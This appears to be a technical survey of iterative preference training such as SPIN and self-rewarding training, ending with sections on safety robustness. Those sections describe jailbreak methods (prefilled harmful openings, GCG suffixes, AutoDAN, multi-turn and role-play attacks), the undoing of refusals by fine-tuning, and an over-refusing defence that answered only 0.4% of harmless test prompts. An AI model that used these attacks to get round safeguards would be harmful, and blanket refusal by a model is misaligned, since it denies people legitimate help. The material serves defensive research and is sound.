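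Language models can also write their own training tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model proposes coding problems and then tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers by running code. The proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, except that a problem the solver never solves gets no reward. This favours the hardest problems that the solver can sometimes solve. *R-Zero* (2025) rewards the proposer most when the solver's answers agree with each other half the time, which favours problems of medium difficulty for the solver.

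Both methods improved mathematical reasoning without any human-written training problems, but neither result isolates the effect of difficulty, because the models also gained a large supply of new tasks. *R-Zero* has no checker and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. As its tasks got harder, the accuracy of these labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Labels for self-generated preference pairs could also become less accurate if a model or reward model must judge increasingly difficult cases.

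### The same question with DPO

Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, apply these ideas to preference training. Their method, SAI-DPO, runs eight rounds of DPO on mathematics problems. In each round, the current model answers every selected problem eight times, and one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random to form a pair. The negatives are self-generated, but the experiment varies how hard the prompts are, not how close the two answers are.

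The method chooses problems from topics in which the model makes many errors and favours those that are difficult for the model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 53.7% on eight mathematics tests, compared with 52.0% for random selection. Repeatedly training on the hardest problems gave 50.1%, as did an easy-to-hard curriculum. An easy-to-hard order based on another model's difficulty ratings gave 49.9%, so here too a preset order did not help. Topic mattered more than difficulty, since removing the topic component lowered the average by 2.3 points and removing the difficulty component lowered it by 1.2.

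Rao and colleagues also compared filters, after removing problems that the model always or never solved:

| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest half | 34,000 | 43.3% |
| Hardest half | 34,000 | 52.1% |
| Hardest 70% | 48,000 | 53.7% |
| All | 67,000 | 53.8% |

This result is nearly the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues found with general instructions, where the easiest 30% of prompts gave the best results. The two experiments define "hard" differently. Here, even the hardest remaining problem has at least one right answer among eight, verified by a program, so the chosen response is sound. A hard instruction in Xiao and colleagues' experiment may have had no good response to choose. Difficult prompts seem useful when the model can produce a reliable chosen response to them.

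Leaving out the easiest 30% of the pairs saved training time without improving the result. As the model improves over the rounds, more of its groups are entirely correct and yield no pair. Rao and colleagues expect training to level off when too few mixed groups remain.

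## What happens to self-generated negatives over repeated rounds

Extra rounds of fresh negatives may stop helping as the rejected responses get closer to the chosen ones. The two responses may become so similar that the model learns little from their difference, or that the judge can no longer rank them reliably. The model's responses may also lose variety, so that sampling more of them adds nothing new. These problems tend to occur together, but some methods rule one of them out. SPIN, for example, has no judge because it always treats the dataset's response as the chosen one.

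### SPIN's shrinking gains

In 2024, Chen and colleagues, who developed SPIN, ran it for four rounds on a version of Zephyr-7B whose only fine-tuning had been supervised. They averaged the model's scores on six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Round | Average of six tests | Gain | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
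|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.1 | | 26.8 | 43.7 |
| 1 | 60.8 | 2.7 | 35.1 | 49.2 |
| 2 | 62.1 | 1.3 | 35.8 | 55.2 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 0.9 | 38.1 | 54.9 |
| 4 | 63.2 | 0.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that new rounds are necessary because training for longer on the first round's pairs levelled off below the second round's score. But a new round changes both the negatives and the reference model, and either could explain the gain. Replacing the reference model restores every pair's gradient weight and lets the model move further from where it began. A run with a new reference and the old negatives would separate the two effects.

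They read the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. Their settings probably contributed. From the third round on, they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value, and in the last round they raised β from 0.1 to 5. If training reached the exact minimum of SPIN's loss, each round would give (up to a normalising constant)

log(p_new / p_data) = (1 − 1/β) · log(p_old / p_data)

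where p_data is the distribution of the dataset's responses and p_old and p_new are the model before and after the round. At β = 5 the factor is 0.8, so even a perfect final round would close only a fifth of the remaining distance. At β = 0.1 the factor is −9, which means that the exact minimum lies far beyond the target on the other side. Real runs stop long before they get there, but SPIN with a low β seems to depend on stopping early.

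The model could still improve after SPIN had nearly stopped helping. When Chen and colleagues followed the fourth round with ordinary DPO on about 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4, the average score rose to 64.1 and the TruthfulQA score rose by 5 points. This suggests that SPIN's fixed set of chosen responses limited improvement more than the model did.

The negatives don't always get harder, either. One prompt asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of nearby towns. The dataset's response includes a disclaimer about having no current data, and the model's responses after the first two rounds open with a similar one. After the third round, the model cites a 2019 report and gives growth rates of 2.3% for Horsham and 2.8% for the region, figures it may well have invented. As a negative, that response would be easier to distinguish from the dataset's response than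 the earlier ones.

### SPACE and the decline after the peak

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, ran SPIN for five rounds and found that its scores eventually fell. They also tested self-play versions of two other losses. IPO pushes the margin toward a fixed target, and SimPO uses probabilities averaged over a response's length, with no reference model. The figures are averages over ten tests:

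| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 44.9 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 47.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, IPO version | 44.9 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 44.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, SimPO version | 44.9 | 45.5 | 45.8 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPACE | 44.9 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
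| Mistral-7B, IPO version | 48.4 | 48.5 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO version | 48.4 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |

The rise and fall is clear on Zephyr. On Mistral, SPIN fluctuates and the IPO version hardly moves. The SimPO version's recovery in the last round depends on a single test score that is about 10 points above its neighbours and is probably a misprint. Without those 10 points, the average would be 48.4.

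On the six tests that Chen and colleagues used, this rerun of SPIN on Zephyr rises from 57.4 to 61.2 in three rounds, then falls to 60.6 and 60.2 in the next two. The original run was still improving slightly in its fourth round. Its smaller learning rate and larger β may have prevented a similar decline.

SPACE's explanation for the decline is that SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between two rewards, each of the form r = log(p/p_old). If the chosen and rejected responses were the same text, the gap would be 0 whatever the model did, so the loss could not stop it from drifting. SPACE instead trains the model to classify each response separately as real or generated:

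loss = −log σ(r(chosen)) − log σ(−r(rejected))

With identical texts, this loss is smallest at r = 0, so the model stays where it is.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because two responses of equal quality are rarely the same text. When they are different samples from the same distribution, Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's loss is also smallest if the model does not change, though the loss pulls a drifting model back only weakly at β = 0.1. Suppose the model drifts until one response has r = 1 and the other r = −1, and either is equally likely to be the chosen one. The average SPIN loss then rises by only 0.005, compared with 0.24 for SPACE. At β = 1, SPIN's loss would rise by 0.43, so a larger β might stabilise SPIN without a new loss. Comparing SPACE with SPIN at β = 1 would show how much SPACE's separate terms contribute.

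Another advantage of the separate terms is that the reward of the dataset's responses rose in SPACE's first round and then hovered around zero. In SPIN's first round, that reward fell along with the reward of the model's own responses, which is likelihood displacement. Even so, SPIN nearly matched SPACE on Zephyr for three rounds, and most of the difference appeared afterward.

### When the chosen responses improve too

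Self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes beyond SPIN's fixed dataset. The model writes both responses in each preference pair and judges them itself, then trains with DPO to prefer its best answer to its worst.

Over repeated rounds, the rejected responses improve along with the chosen ones. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked this in Llama-3.1-8B over four rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two grew more alike.

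They prove that this similarity limits what DPO can learn. If h_w and h_l are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, then the difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities is at most

C · |h_w − h_l|

where C depends on the pair. The DPO update is this difference times a bounded weight, so it shrinks to zero as the representations converge. The proof assumes a one-to-one match between texts and representations, and it says nothing about how quickly the limit bites in practice. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale small gradients, so training may continue at full speed in a noisier direction. The self-rewarding run in fact kept improving, from 13.3% to 19.9%, though slowly.

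Their remedy takes the two responses from different points in training. It runs as follows in each round:

1. Sample seven responses to each prompt from the current model and seven from the initial model. The current model scores all of them.
2. Take the current model's best response as the chosen one and the worst of all 14 as the rejected one.
3. Train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and sample seven more responses from it.
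4. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response, use it instead.
5. Train the current model on the revised pairs.

Because each round includes two training runs, they compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They also tested the older negatives alone, without steps 3 and 4. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 8.7%:

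| Round | Self-rewarding | With the older model's negatives | With older negatives and future chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 14.4% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 21.0% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 24.8% | |
| 4 | 19.9% | 25.7% | |

(For the full method's first round, the paper elsewhere gives 24.1%, probably through a swap of digits.)

The older negatives account for most of the gain. Adding them also doubles the number of responses from which the worst is picked, which could help even if their age made no difference. The first round gives a rough check, because the current and initial models are still identical and only the number of responses differs. The advantage is 1.1 points in that round and 5.8 by the fourth, so the larger pool probably explains only part of it, unless the pool's effect builds up over the rounds.

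The full method also did better on other models, but the gains varied widely. It raised the win rate from 21.5% to 34.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 25.5% to 30.6% on Mistral-7B, and from 35.6% to 38.7% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On the smallest Llama, with 3 billion parameters, the two methods were almost level at about 3.4%. Each figure comes from the method's best round, chosen using the same benchmarks that measure the result.

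Some of the improvement carried over to tests unlike the training prompts. The full method's best accuracy was 56.3% on GSM8K and 54.4% on TruthfulQA, compared with 55.0% and 51.9% for self-rewarding. The GSM8K difference is about the size of the sampling error.

### A judge that can no longer rank the responses

Near-identical responses are also hard to judge, so the self-rewarding results could reflect wrong labels as well as weak gradients. The quality of the judge evidently matters, since both methods improved when Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with those of a separate 13-billion-parameter judge. But the method with older negatives still performed better, so the better judge did not remove the benefit of wider gaps.

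In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied self-judging without preference pairs. In their main runs, Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems and checked their own answers, and each model then trained on the answers it had accepted. This method uses no rejected responses, so training can't stall from pairs whose responses are too similar.

The paper measures the judge's contribution by the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If a model gets 60% of problems right and 64% of its accepted answers are right, the gap is 4 points. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models of every size. In a preference run, a gap of zero would mean that the judge's chosen responses were no better than a random selection.

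In another test, Song and colleagues varied the model generating the answers while keeping the judge fixed. The gap generally shrank as the generator became more capable, because the remaining errors were harder to detect. More capable judges widened the gap. On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point for every model they tested. A model that can't answer a trivia question correctly usually can't identify a wrong answer to it either, so repeated self-judging is unlikely to correct these errors.

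As the judge weakens, fewer of its labels are useful. If it ranks 90% of pairs correctly, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 80 in every 100 pairs. At 60%, the surplus is only 20. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes with a common cause push the model in the same direction. The next round then starts from the resulting model.

The averaged reference model in Fu and Xue's TPMM-DPO should dilute the mistakes of any one round, but it can't remove a bias that affects every round. Restarting from the initial model each round is a stronger precaution, and it kept personality traits from building up in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. But a restart also discards useful progress stored only in the weights, which the model then has to relearn from the new data.

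### Responses that grow longer

Length is the best-documented example of a bias that accumulates. *AIPO* compares UltraFeedback's responses, which come from other models, with pairs written by Mistral-7B. Training on the self-written pairs raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.4% to 25.2%, but the length-controlled rate only from 20.8% to 23.7%. The average response grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from longer responses, and further rounds made the problem worse.

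The two responses in each self-written pair were much more alike from the beginning. Their average sentence similarity was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for UltraFeedback's pairs. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses differed by about 3 on average, compared with about 100 for UltraFeedback.

*AIPO* suggests that separating such similar responses produces gradients that are too large, whereas *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* argues that the gradients vanish. Neither accounts for length specifically. A more likely explanation is that a judge's slight preference for longer answers decides more of the pairs when the two responses hardly differ in quality. Many of the pairs then train the model toward longer answers, though each has only a small effect.

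*AIPO* proposes a loss that gives more weight to pairs the reference model already ranks correctly. At the start of a round, a pair's weight is β · σ(αβs), where s is the log of the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's under the reference model, and α is a small constant. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a pair with s = 20 gets about 10% more weight than one with s = −20. Because longer responses have lower probabilities, this weighting also tends to favour pairs whose chosen response is shorter. The loss also includes a likelihood term for the chosen response. At a given response length, models trained this way scored higher than models trained with DPO.

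The method therefore gives the hardest pairs slightly less influence, at least when "hard" means the model ranks them wrongly. Using older negatives doesn't by itself stop responses from getting longer. In the self-rewarding experiment, responses grew from 1,324 to 1,882 characters over four ordinary rounds, and to 2,063 over two rounds of the full method.

### Loss of variety

Iterative training needs a model to produce both better and worse responses to the same prompt. If the responses are all nearly the same, even a perfect judge can't find one that is much better than another.

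Song and colleagues measured variety by the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Over the rounds, this chance rose for small k, as it should when a model improves, but fell for large k. The model had therefore stopped finding correct answers to some problems it could previously solve in many tries. They suspected that the model had settled on wrong answers that its judge kept accepting.

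To check this, they replaced the judge for the 7-billion-parameter model. The decline disappeared when they used known correct answers as the labels. It remained when they used a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, because even a much stronger judge repeatedly accepted some wrong answers. At least in mathematics, this loss of variety comes from wrong labels, not from repetition itself.

However, correct labels don't preserve every kind of variety. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) also used known answers, and compared repeated supervised fine-tuning, repeated DPO and a mixture of the two. Under all three, Mistral-7B's solutions became more alike in their wording, meaning and equations, though DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than supervised fine-tuning did. A model can still reach the right answer while using fewer ways of getting there. This matters for training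 on new negatives because a model with fewer kinds of solution also has fewer kinds of mistake to learn from.

Sampling more responses per prompt helps only temporarily. In the SPACE experiments, generating three responses per prompt instead of one raised Mistral's average score from 50.2 to 51.3 in the first round, but by the third round both versions scored 51.8. Generating seven did no better than three, and training took almost four times as long as with one.

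### Rising against fixed difficulty

The self-rewarding experiment is also a test of whether negatives should get harder. In the ordinary version, they improve with the model. With the older model's responses available, they stay at about the same absolute quality, so the pairs become easier as the chosen responses improve. The second version did better, which seems to contradict the two multi-round experiments described earlier in which narrowing the gap worked best:

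| Experiment | Source of the label | Negatives that get harder | Negatives at a fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, requested scores | The instruction asks for a worse answer | 25.9% | 23.7% |
| APASI, image descriptions | The method inserts false sentences | Best of four schedules | Lower, whether easy or hard |
| Self-rewarding, Llama-3.1-8B | The model scores its own answers | 19.9% | 25.7% |

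(The percentages are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in the last round, and can't be compared between experiments.)

One explanation is that Xu and colleagues' method and APASI both determine which response should be worse before generating it, so narrowing the gap between responses doesn't make the label depend on a judge that has trouble telling them apart. In self-rewarding training, the labels become less reliable each time the gap narrows.

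The size of the remaining gap between preferred and rejected responses may also matter. The schedules of Xu and colleagues and of APASI both stopped at a gap their designers chose, while the gap in self-rewarding training had no set minimum and kept shrinking. These results are compatible if moderately hard negatives help and near-ties don't, but no run here varies label reliability and gap size separately.

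A second, smaller comparison in the self-rewarding paper holds the chosen responses constant. It compares standard SPIN with a version that rejects the lowest-scored of several responses, which makes the negatives easier. The easier version had a higher length-controlled win rate in all four rounds, by 0.7 to 1.7 points. This is weak evidence, because the advantage did not appear consistently on Arena-Hard and neither version beat the starting model until the fourth round. But the result agrees with the first comparison, and here the model's judgement affects only which response is rejected.

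### Transfer to harder problems

During iterative training, a model can keep improving on the kind of prompt it trains on while getting worse at others. Wu and colleagues checked for this by training Mistral-7B on GSM8K over several rounds and then testing it on algebra problems from MATH, which have five difficulty levels.

Repeated supervised fine-tuning, whether alone or alternated with DPO, made the model worse at the algebra problems, while repeated DPO alone made it better. Both methods used the model's own correct solutions, but only DPO also used its wrong ones. This is some evidence that self-generated negatives help a skill carry over, although the two losses differ in other ways. The experiment did not control how hard the negatives were.

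Wu and colleagues are less positive about the DPO result. They measure disparity as the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest. The disparity widened over the rounds, and they conclude that the model improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. But the disparity can also widen when accuracy rises on both levels, if it rises proportionally more on the easiest. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the disparity would go from 0.75 to 0.80.

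The gains within each benchmark also came mostly from greater reliability. Wu and colleagues gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had missed but models from later rounds had solved, and it solved nearly all of them. Repeated training had made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, with little sign of new abilities.

How much DPO helped depended on how good the model was initially. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B answered 40% of questions correctly after its initial fine-tuning. Repeated supervised training raised this to 53.9%, and repeated DPO raised it to 48.5%. Mistral-7B started at 63% and reached 68.9% with supervised training and 71.0% with DPO. Wu and colleagues suggest switching to methods that include DPO when more than half of a model's sampled answers are right. One of their own results doesn't fit this rule, because Mistral was right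 only 14% of the time on MATH and still did best with a mixture of the two methods.

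## Does the gained robustness survive new attacks and further training?

A patch against known attacks can look just like a general improvement in safety when the test prompts are similar to the training data. To tell the two apart, researchers need to change something after training: the subject of the request, the form of the attack, what the attacker knows about the model, or the model's weights.

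### Four tests of durability

| Test | What the tester does | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen harm categories | Leaves some kinds of harm out of training, then asks about them | The model learned a list of forbidden subjects |
| New attack families | Disguises requests in ways that training never included | The model learned to recognise a format |
| Adaptive attackers | Lets an attacker query the finished model and revise its attempts | The weak points moved instead of disappearing |
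| Harmless fine-tuning | Trains the finished model on an ordinary task, then repeats the safety tests | The refusals rest on a small change that other training can undo |

The first test is the easiest to run badly because a new set of harmful prompts usually covers the same kinds of harm as the training data. A good score may then show only that the model handles new wording. The third test takes a lot of work because the attacker has to start again for each model.

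A model that refuses everything would pass the first three tests perfectly, so they mean little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example. A defence called LLM-LAT stopped nearly all harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4% on XSTest, a set of prompts that merely sound dangerous.

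### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses to the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training mainly changes these first few tokens and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was, which they call shallow safety alignment.

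Part of their evidence comes from base models, which have had no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening lowered Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only has to make the opening likely.

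They also compared the next-token probabilities of base and safety-trained models at each token of a harmful response. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterward. An attacker can exploit this by supplying the start of the response. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful response, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

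The DPO loss allows training to suppress a harmful response by changing only its first token, because the loss depends only on each response's total log-probability, summed over its tokens. At β = 0.1, training can reach a margin of 2 by making the first token of the harmful response about 485 million times less likely, without changing the probabilities of later tokens. Spreading the same reduction over 100 tokens gives exactly the same loss, but only a model trained this second way still resists once an attacker has supplied the first token.

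Self-generated negatives could make the problem worse. Qi, Panda and colleagues point out that RLHF scores the model's own responses, and that a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for how it would have continued. The same should hold for iterative DPO, since a pair of refusals contains no example of recovering from a bad start. Staged-Competence did lower the probability of harmful text well past the opening, but it used a fixed dataset in which every rejected response was unsafe.

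### Making refusals deeper

The remedy that Qi, Panda and colleagues propose is to train on recovery examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful response and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse at once. The other half, it learned to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful response. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve helpfulness. These are attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

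| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG), HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG), AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst of many sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two rows test almost exactly what the model was trained on, so the others are better evidence. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. The researchers ran this search against each finished model, so GCG counts as both a new attack family and an adaptive attacker. Its success rate still fell by half or more.

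Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, build on the same idea. They object that DPO stops raising the probability of a refusal as soon as the refusal is somewhat ahead of the harmful response. Their loss, DOOR, separates the two goals:

loss = −log π(refusal | request, first part of harmful response) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · log[ π(harmful) / π_ref(harmful) ] )

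The first term keeps raising the refusal's probability at full strength, even after a harmful opening. The second lowers the harmful response's probability and fades as that probability drops below the reference model's. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". For Llama-3-8B, the attack success rates were:

| Method | Supplied opening | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | Refusal rate on XSTest |
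|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Fine-tuning on recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO with recovery examples | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 40.4% |

(AutoDAN also searches for an effective prompt but keeps it readable. Multi-turn attacks approach the harmful request gradually over a conversation.)

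DOOR beat DPO on every attack tested, without the rise in refusals on XSTest. The recovery-based methods all helped little against multi-turn attacks, though W-DOOR lowered the attacks' success rate on Gemma-2-2B from 55.4% to 34.7%. DPO also made refusals after a harmful opening less likely than in the original model, which again looks like likelihood displacement. It still improved on the original because it suppressed the harmful text even more.

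Zhao and colleagues' table shows that resistance to supplied openings is not a reliable sign of general robustness, although they treat it as one. Representation rerouting, which changes a model's internal representations of harmful content, did much worse than the recovery-based methods against supplied openings but better than all of them against the other three attacks. A developer who tested only one family of attacks would therefore have ranked the methods wrongly.

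Later work starts from the same diagnosis. *ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts that training acts on a few positions and has the model use them to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it responds. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the cause is a training signal that weakens at later positions. Their method penalises tokens that, in harmful contexts, the base model favours more than the safety-trained model does. It reduced the success rate of attacks that supply the start of the response from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B.

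### What harmless fine-tuning removes

Developers often fine-tune a released model for a task that has nothing to do with safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues did this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had given harmful responses to 1.5% of requests, and then repeated the HEx-PHI test:

| Fine-tuning task | Original model | Original model, with warm-up | With recovery training | With recovery training and warm-up |
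|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Recovery training clearly helped. But starting with very small updates and increasing them over the first ten steps (warm-up) removed most of the damage on the first two tasks without any change to the safety training.

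Warm-up works because the harm happens early. In one run on dialogue summaries, the rate had reached 22.1% after ten steps and was 25.5% after more than 600. The researchers suggest that earlier training has made the model very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", while the new examples start directly with the answer. The first few tokens therefore produce large gradients, which also disturb the openings of refusals.

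Update size probably also matters for comparisons between models. Gemma-1.1-7B, fine-tuned at a quarter of the learning rate, started at 1.8% and ended between 2.0% and 2.9% on the same tasks. A claim that one safety method survives fine-tuning better than another is therefore hard to interpret unless both models went through the same fine-tuning.

They also tried a loss that keeps the first five tokens close to the original model's. Without warm-up, it gave no protection on dialogue summaries (23.1%). When the new data were 100 deliberately harmful examples, the rate rose to 89.4% with warm-up alone, but to only 4.6% with the constraint added. Recovery training on its own left the rate at 55.2% after harmful fine-tuning. The constraint protects a company that controls its own fine-tuning service, but someone who has the weights can use another loss.

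Bach and colleagues ran the harmless test on four models, using a general instruction dataset and LoRA. They then measured harmful responses to AdvBench requests:

| Model | Usual safety training | With their method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7% | 4.7% |

On the oldest model, recovery examples also gave 4.4%. On the newer ones, the method removed only about half of the harm.

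A second experiment applied the method after fine-tuning, as a repair. Harmful responses to plain requests fell to 1.0% or less on three models, but attacks that supplied the opening of the response still succeeded 44.5% of the time. A model tested only with plain requests can seem to have recovered its safety, so the fourth test should include attacks.

### Attackers that improve every round

The research on deeper refusals does not change the difficulty of the prompts. Another approach trains an attacker model to write harder prompts as the defending model improves. This affects pair difficulty only indirectly, if the method uses pairs at all.

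The early version is MART, described by Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*. The attacker started from about 1,700 prompts written by people. In each round it wrote new ones, and the prompts that drew unsafe responses became its next training data. The defender, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, learned by supervised fine-tuning on its own responses that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. There were no rejected responses. A reward model gave these rates of unsafe responses:

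| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts of the same kinds | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's adversarial prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The gain carried over to prompts from another source, though it was slightly smaller there. Between the first and last rounds, helpfulness scores fell by 3 to 4% on the researchers' own prompts and hardly changed on AlpacaEval. Neither evaluation directly tests for over-refusal.

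The last row of the table is the most relevant to scheduling because it shows that an evolving attacker doesn't guarantee a steady supply of hard examples. The attacker kept training, but the defender improved faster, so the prompts became easier for the defender even if they became harder in absolute terms. Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because it had become hard to collect enough data for a fifth.

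Later methods use reinforcement learning and update the attacker and defender continuously or in alternation. In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles. It rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose, or a harmless one to look suspicious, and then responds to the rewritten request. The defender loses reward for harmful responses and for refusing harmless requests. Half of the 26,000 starting prompts are harmless, which discourages blanket refusal.

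Their most informative comparison is with a defender that trained on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions of Qwen2.5-14B also trained on ordinary instructions to keep their conversational ability:

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful responses | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, harmful responses | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful responses | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
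| DAN role-play attacks, harmful responses | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play did better on three of the four attack sets. Its largest gain in percentage points was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting prompts. It had no gain on DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks. Without the ordinary instructions, self-play did better on DAN too, by 4.0% to 12.2%, but both models lost much of their conversational quality.

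Liu and colleagues also ran attackers that adapt to the finished model. PAIR's success on the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, in which another model plans an attack over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. On the 7-billion-parameter model it succeeded 80% of the time. Because these comparisons are with the original models, they don't show whether a defender trained on fixed attacks would have resisted these attacks just as well.

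*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trains separate attacker and defender models. The researchers argue that a model that can write good attacks is already unsafe as a defender. The defender writes two responses to each attack, a judge picks the better one, and the pair goes into the DPO loss. This is therefore preference training with self-generated negatives, on prompts that an opponent keeps trying to make harder. The attacker is rewarded for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or deflect a harmless one. If it were rewarded for any bad response, it could win by provoking gibberish. The researchers report better resistance to adaptive attacks than earlier defences, without a loss of general ability.

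In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) also use two models but train them in turns, freezing one while the other learns. They first teach the attacker 20 styles of rewriting, because an ordinary safety-trained model tends to refuse the task.

Two of these papers offer a theoretical guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. They argue that the defender can always refuse, and that if any prompt did better for the attacker than a refusal, the attacker would switch to it. Wen and colleagues extend the result from the defender's average response to every response it might give. But a real attacker samples a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and "safe" here means safe according to the reward model. The proofs describe the result of perfect training, so they are little help in judging a model after a finite run.

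### Varied attacks or harder ones

An attacker that keeps adapting may improve robustness because its prompts get harder or because they are more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This shows that a changing opponent keeps attacks varied, but the attacker-only run didn't train a defender, so it can't show how much the variety contributed to robustness.

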